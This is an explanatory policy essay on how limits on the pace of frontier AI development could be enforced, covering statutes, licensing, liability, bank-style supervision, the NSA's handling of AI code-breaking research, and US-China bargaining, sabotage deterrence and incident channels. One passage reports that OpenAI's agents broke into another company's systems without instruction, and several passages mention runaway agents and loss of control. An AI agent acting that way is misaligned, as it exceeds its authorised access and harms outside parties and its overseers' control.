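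These studies may miss cartels that collapsed at once or were never found, because economists mostly learn about cartels that operated legally or that the authorities caught. If Congress allowed a pacing agreement, its members could meet openly, keep written records and go to court, a large advantage over most modern cartels.

### Legal routes to a binding limit

| Route | Who would have to act | When it takes effect | Strongest sanction |
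|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Usually after a breach | Fines, court orders or prison |
| Licensing | Congress, then a regulator | Before training or release | Loss of permission to operate |
| Liability | Courts or legislatures | After somebody suffers harm | Damages |
| Contract | The companies | After a breach | Agreed damages or a lost deposit |
| Supervision | Congress, then a regulator | Continuously | Limits on growth, dismissal of executives |

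A **statute** has the great advantage of not needing every company's consent. Amodei wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and broader limits on pace. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. If a model takes eight weeks to build, as in the earlier example, that wait would slow progress by 52–62%, compared with 20% for Anthropic's own two-week wait.

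The companies have not united behind one bill. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed in July on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of five companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and found varied proposals without clear rules.

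Congress has not united either. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A federal statute weaker than the state laws it replaces could leave companies less bound than before.

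A statute also needs penalties large enough to deter. Under California's SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Deterring the follower in the worked example would take a fine of nearly a sixth of the prize. Few legislatures would set one that high, so the power to stop a training run is more useful.

Courts are also slow, and an AI race could be over before they rule. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not rule against the company until August 2024.

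**Licensing** avoids the delay, because a company must get permission first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants and stations inspectors at them. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years. Such power could make a promise credible even if the regulator caught only some breaches. In the worked example, the follower hopes to get 6 by locking in. If losing its licence would leave it with nothing, a 26% chance of losing it would be enough for the deal to hold.

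Sacks's warning about capture applies most strongly to licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for forty years from 1938 and admitted no new major carrier. An AI regulator that kept out new developers in the same way might make pacing easier, since cartels fail when new competitors arrive, but it would also give the existing developers a monopoly.

**Liability** makes companies pay for the harm they cause. It requires no agreement among competitors, so it raises no antitrust problem, and it covers developers that refuse to sign pledges. It also makes racing less attractive where outsiders would suffer most of the damage. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the developer has $100 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, so it may go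 ahead for a profit of $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the expected damage and the expected payment. Liability would not deter a developer that expected to win everything or to leave nobody able to sue.

A **contract with penalties** is what the café owner's cook needed, but for competing AI developers the first obstacle is antitrust law, since a court won't enforce an illegal agreement. American courts also refuse to enforce agreed damages that far exceed a reasonable estimate of the loss. A developer that stood to lose a huge deposit could argue that nobody can estimate what a few months' lead is worth, and that the deposit was therefore an unlawful penalty.

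Contracts with customers and suppliers may work better. A government agency could buy AI only from companies that accept a limit, and a company that falsely certified its compliance could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. A cloud provider could write the same limit into its terms. However, the strength of the threat to end a contract depends on how important the customer is to the developer, and a developer close to a decisive lead might give up the contract.

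Bank-style **supervision** combines inspection with the power to act. American bank supervisors can read confidential records and order changes without first winning a lawsuit. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted until June 2025 and gave the bank's management a strong reason to fix the problems.

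Supervisors can notice a company's problems and still act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervision had not kept up. AI companies may grow even faster, and they can pay more than any government to hire people who understand their models.

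Supervision still looks like the best match for pacing, provided a statute lets the supervisor stop training. Cartels often fail because their members can't agree on new terms when conditions change. A supervisor could adjust the limit for all companies without asking them to renegotiate. It could also read the trade secrets that competitors shouldn't show each other.

### The government and AI code-breaking

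In late 2026 the US government tried to restrain one kind of AI research without any of these laws. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

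The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both planned to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule.

The statement did not announce a pause in research. The companies defended testing what their models can do, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises that report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and adds, citing The Information, that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff in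 mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematics that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

Reports conflict on the NSA's role. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing such accounts.

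Even so, two fierce competitors coordinated what they would disclose about a dangerous ability without a new statute or an antitrust exemption. This was easier than agreeing to a general slowdown. Neither company needs to break encryption to sell its products, so each gives up little by restricting that work. The government also has its own experts on the subject and a strong interest in keeping the findings from China.

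VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Secret control may prevent a dangerous release, but it does little to solve the commitment problem, because a developer that holds back a model at the government's request needs to know that its rivals received the same request and obeyed it.

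## Agreements between the United States and China

Washington can ask every American developer to hold back a model, but it can't give Chinese developers the same instruction. Amodei therefore thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. He expects that Chinese projects, if they got ahead, would take the safety risks that American companies avoid. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that even if nothing went wrong, those projects could then "militarily dominate democracies".

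Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and both countries progress at the same rate. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up in seven months. If the Americans halve their speed instead, the Chinese catch up in 14 months, during which the Americans make seven months' worth of progress at their normal rate. Either way, when the Chinese catch up, the Americans are seven months behind where they would have been without the slowdown.

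### How long the lead is

A seven-month American lead is realistic for released models. At the start of 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison excludes models that companies use only internally, such as the one Anthropic had in November, so the true lead could be longer.

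Amodei hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but an average lead would not cover even one year. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The United States could probably delay that long on its own. Lifland and Amodei disagree about China partly because they disagree about how long safety research will take.

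The American lead looks much bigger in hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports an estimate that Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Yet Chinese models have stayed close. Anthropic says this is because Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent American ones in foreign data centres, and copy American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

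If that explanation is right, the American lead may last longer than the arithmetic above implies, because developers that learn from American models have less to learn when those models improve more slowly. Suppose halving American progress also cut Chinese progress by a quarter. China would then need 28 months to close a seven-month gap, and the slowdown would gain 14 months. *America First*, an essay on Substack, goes further, describing the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model and asking whether it could pace AI progress unilaterally. However, China might use its remaining chips better once it had to do its own research, which would weaken the argument.

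Bauschard doubts that a single number can describe the lead. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI working in factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what a country can do to its rival, for example by letting it attack the rival's infrastructure in ways the rival can't detect or repair. By that standard, a seven-month gap on tests might be decisive in cyberwarfare but hardly matter in drone production, which also needs minerals, factories and trained engineers.

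### Chip controls, distillation and bad faith

Chip controls hold China back, which gives the United States more time to slow down safely. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. By Powell's reasoning, anything that slows a shift in power should also make a deal easier to keep.

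But Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports several Chinese researchers' replies. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei is openly trying to widen the American lead while saying that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on them.

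After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials made a matching complaint, accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the US government issued a formal warning in September. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that unauthorised distillation was rapidly closing the gap. If so, every model an American company releases helps its rivals catch up. Keeping models internal would protect the American lead, but it would also make Beijing less sure how large that lead was.

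*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look aggressive to the other. But neither chip controls nor distillation is good evidence of how a government would behave under a deal. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Washington would honour an agreement, and that a trustworthy American government would restrict chips 80% of the time while an untrustworthy one always would. New restrictions should then lower that one-in-three estimate only to about 29%. Similarly, Chinese companies have a commercial reason to distil American models whatever Beijing intends. Each government may be treating actions that a sincere rival would probably take too as proof of bad faith.

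### Whether a race would invite an attack

Some people think the danger of war gives both countries a reason to agree. Katzke and Futerman, for example, point out that a state about to lose a race for decisive military advantage has a motive to attack before its rival finishes. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He writes that a large American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

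In the worked example, the leader races because it expects to decline. A follower that expects the leader to pull away for good also expects to decline, so it has the same reason to race. American officials may fear that China is catching up, while Chinese officials fear that self-improving AI will soon put the United States out of reach. Both would then have a reason to act early, even though they can't both be right.

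The United States once considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear weapons programme. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the programme, possibly by force, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States held back even though China could not have struck its cities, which suggests that states tolerate a great deal before they attack. An attack on American data centres today would be riskier, because the United States has nuclear weapons.

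The argument also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon, or doesn't think it would be decisive, has no reason to attack and less reason to sign an agreement. But Beijing could want a deal even if it doesn't fear American domination. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party is confident it can control Chinese developers, and that it worries more about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power.

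### Sabotage as a restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could deter states from seeking AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals can spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because each state knows this, none makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the major powers are already roughly in this position and should make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on what would trigger a response.

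The worked example shows why threats of sabotage could help. The one-year deal fails because the follower can get 6 next year by locking in. Suppose successful sabotage would reduce the value of an attempt to lock in to 3. If only the leader could sabotage the other side, its sabotage would have to succeed at least 52% of the time for the deal to hold. If both sides could do it equally well, a success rate of about 25% would be enough, because the threat would also make racing now less attractive to the leader. Threats of sabotage could therefore serve as a guarantee for the United States and China, since no outside power can provide one.

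However, a state can only sabotage a project that it has found. Large data centres are visible, but a decisive new training method may not be. The state also has no obvious moment to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI models improve gradually, and even a model's developer may not know in advance whether it will be decisive. If the state waits until it is certain, it may be too late, but if it acts sooner, it may attack an ordinary commercial project.

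Sabotage may not stop a project for long either. The Stuxnet computer virus, apparently the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its work into a larger secret programme. Developers who expect sabotage will spread out their chips and hide their best models, which would also make an agreement harder to verify.

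The other main danger is escalation. Suppose the leader is making its bid, and the follower expects to get 2 if it does nothing. An attack would either stop the bid, which is worth 5 to the follower, or start a war, which is worth −10. The follower should attack only if the chance of war is below 20%. The leader can raise the chance above 20% by promising to retaliate for any attack, and then continue its bid. But if the follower doesn't believe the promise, it may attack and start the war that the leader was trying to avoid.

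Accidents make this worse, because training runs fail for many reasons and a developer might blame a rival for an ordinary bug. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or the first stage of an attack. The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors requires states to identify a dangerous project and stop it for long enough to matter, without starting a war. Identifying the project seems the least likely of these as long as the best models remain secret.

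### Keeping the lead

On 8 September, Bessent gave the simplest argument against a deal: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." People who share this view want the United States to stay ahead because they don't expect Beijing to slow down even if it signs an agreement. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" so that they can shape the rules. It says their task now is largely to avoid squandering an advantage they already have. Anthropic does not rule out agreements, and Amodei wants to attempt one. He sees the American lead as the protection the United States needs if the attempt fails.

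Keeping the American lead over China is a complete answer only if the lead is long enough for researchers to make AI safe. If the necessary research takes three years and the lead is seven months, American companies must either develop dangerous systems before they understand them or let China go first. Chip controls might stretch the lead to a year or more, but Anthropic's own complaints about smuggling and distillation show how difficult that is.

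The claim that China won't pause is also largely untested, since no American government has offered to pause if China does. The Center for American Progress points out that Bessent's refusal assumes China will not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation could in principle change his position. Lifland's proposal would test the claim. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

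A three-month pause of this kind would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead. That makes it a believable signal by Kydd's standard, because a government bent on dominance would be unlikely to give up so much. But Beijing would learn only what Washington wants now. If the talks failed, the United States would have less time for safety research, and some of the pause's supporters would be less willing to try again.

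### What the follower would want in return

A limit that froze both countries at their present levels would keep China behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept permanent second place. They think Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten China with "throttling", and to give this up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. A threat might get China to negotiate, but Werner and Yuen's work on ceasefires suggests that an agreement made under pressure would be in danger once the pressure eased.

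The alternative is to make second place more attractive. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) model a dangerous technology race in which the leader shares knowledge with followers to give them less reason to race. The title refers to the nuclear bargain, in which states that gave up the bomb were to get help with civilian nuclear power. A country that already receives most of a technology's benefits gains less by rushing to build its own version, and risks losing access if it does.

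How much the follower would demand in a deal depends on what it expects without one. In the worked example, a limit that lets the follower catch up only part of the way gives it 4 and the leader 6. Without a deal, the follower would get 2 if the leader locked in, but up to 5.4 if the leader let it catch up. If the follower sees only a 30% chance that the leader would lock in, it expects about 4.4 and will refuse the 4. The leader won't make up the difference, because it can get 6 by racing. If both sides believe that racing carries slightly more than a 3% chance of ruining them both, a deal can offer each side enough to accept. Washington may therefore find it easier to convince Beijing of the danger than to compensate it.

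Shared knowledge can also strengthen the follower. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Giving China access to a finished model through a monitored service would be safer than giving it the weights or training methods, because the United States could cut off the service. For the same reason, China would hesitate to rely on it.

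A more ambitious proposal, described in a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is a joint US-China lab called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the lab, which would train one base model and then adapt a separate version for each country. If neither country had a better model, the shift in power that ruins the agreement in the worked example would disappear. However, the lab would have to stay ahead of every private developer, and each government would still have to check that the other wasn't running a second project using what its scientists had learned there. The lab would also be very hard to set up, because the two governments can't yet agree even on chip sales.

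Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could trade. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is the most advanced that China may buy with a licence, and that Bessent has seen few orders for it while China builds up its own chip industry. If China is determined not to depend on American chips, it won't agree to much restraint in exchange for more H200s. Better chips would be a stronger offer, but they would also help China catch up faster.

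### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts became much more frequent in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in May, September and November.

Shortly before the September meeting, Chinese state television, CCTV, set out two principles for talks, which the Center for American Progress quotes. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that Washington must prove "the rules are equally effective against its own companies", which CCTV thought should face investigation and outside audits. CCTV also raised the possibility of joint testing for AI abilities that could cause serious harm. Xi had said in a recent speech that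 countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second demand. The United States has restricted the release of some American models while exempting open Chinese models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. But much of the federal government's control over models is secret, so Beijing has little way to tell how strict it is. The United States could give its restraint more weight in the talks by publishing the rules.

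American and Chinese teams discussed AI again just before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two countries agreed on the incident channel and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wu reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could keep problems from escalating.

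At a dinner in New York in November, Bessent said that the next round, in Shenzhen, would cover methods for testing models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called on both sides at the same dinner to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026).

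Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but did not define the term. Bessent announced they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

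Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two leaders could reach it. Neither country has to slow its developers or let the other inspect anything. Keeping the agreement in a war would be harder, because a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and an enemy can't easily see whether a human approved a strike.

### What a first agreement could cover

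Of the five results that Center for American Progress wanted from the September talks, the governments have agreed to two: an emergency channel and further meetings. It also wanted them to define a genuine security threat, publish their latest research on alignment and control, and issue a joint presidential statement about losing control of AI. Those proposals and the governments' own suggest several possible terms for a first agreement:

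| Term | What each side gives up | How the other could check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | Some embarrassing information | Compare alerts with attacks it detects | Agreed in September |
| Human control of major military action | Some speed in war | Hardly at all | Agreed in November, without details |
| Shared testing methods | Some knowledge of what its tests can detect | Try the methods on its own models | On Bessent's agenda for Shenzhen |
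| Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists | Some freedom to release open models | Test released models | Raised by Bessent in August |
| Publishing safety research | A possible commercial advantage | Read it, without knowing what is missing | Proposed by Center for American Progress |
| A wait before new models help build the next | Speed | Inspect developers and their records | Proposed for American companies |

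Incident alerts are a sensible place to start, because they could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. They will help only if the receiving government answers them. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also use an alert to pass off a real attack as an accident. The two sides could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on what evidence should accompany an alert, such as the agents' records and when the developer shut them down.

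Keeping dangerous models from criminals should suit both governments, since neither benefits when a gang can build a biological weapon. But a ban on releasing models with certain abilities would restrict Chinese companies more, because China's leading developers often let anyone download their models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Beijing might suspect that this was the ban's purpose. Pairing the ban with outside audits of the models American companies keep internal would spread the burden more evenly and answer CCTV's second demand.

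A country loses less than it seems by publishing safety research, according to the Center for American Progress, because keeping a good control method to itself only raises the chance that somebody else loses control of a model. But safety methods can also make models more useful. Training from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. The two governments would probably do best to begin by sharing methods for detecting deception or containing agents, which do less to improve a model's abilities.

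The waiting period is the only term in the table that would slow development directly, and its effect is small enough that a country would gain little by cheating. Lifland estimates that a country that secretly ignored the rule would reach fully automated AI research about two months sooner than if it had complied. American and Chinese models are seven months apart on average, so a follower that cheated would probably remain behind. A leader that cheated would extend its lead by the same two months, which China might consider a better reason to refuse.

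Such a rule would need inspectors inside developers in both countries, and neither government has accepted such inspections. The two governments could first apply the same waiting period at home and let their own evaluators publish the results, as METR does at Anthropic. Each government could then drop the rule if the other country's reports stopped or became implausible. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are also expected to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
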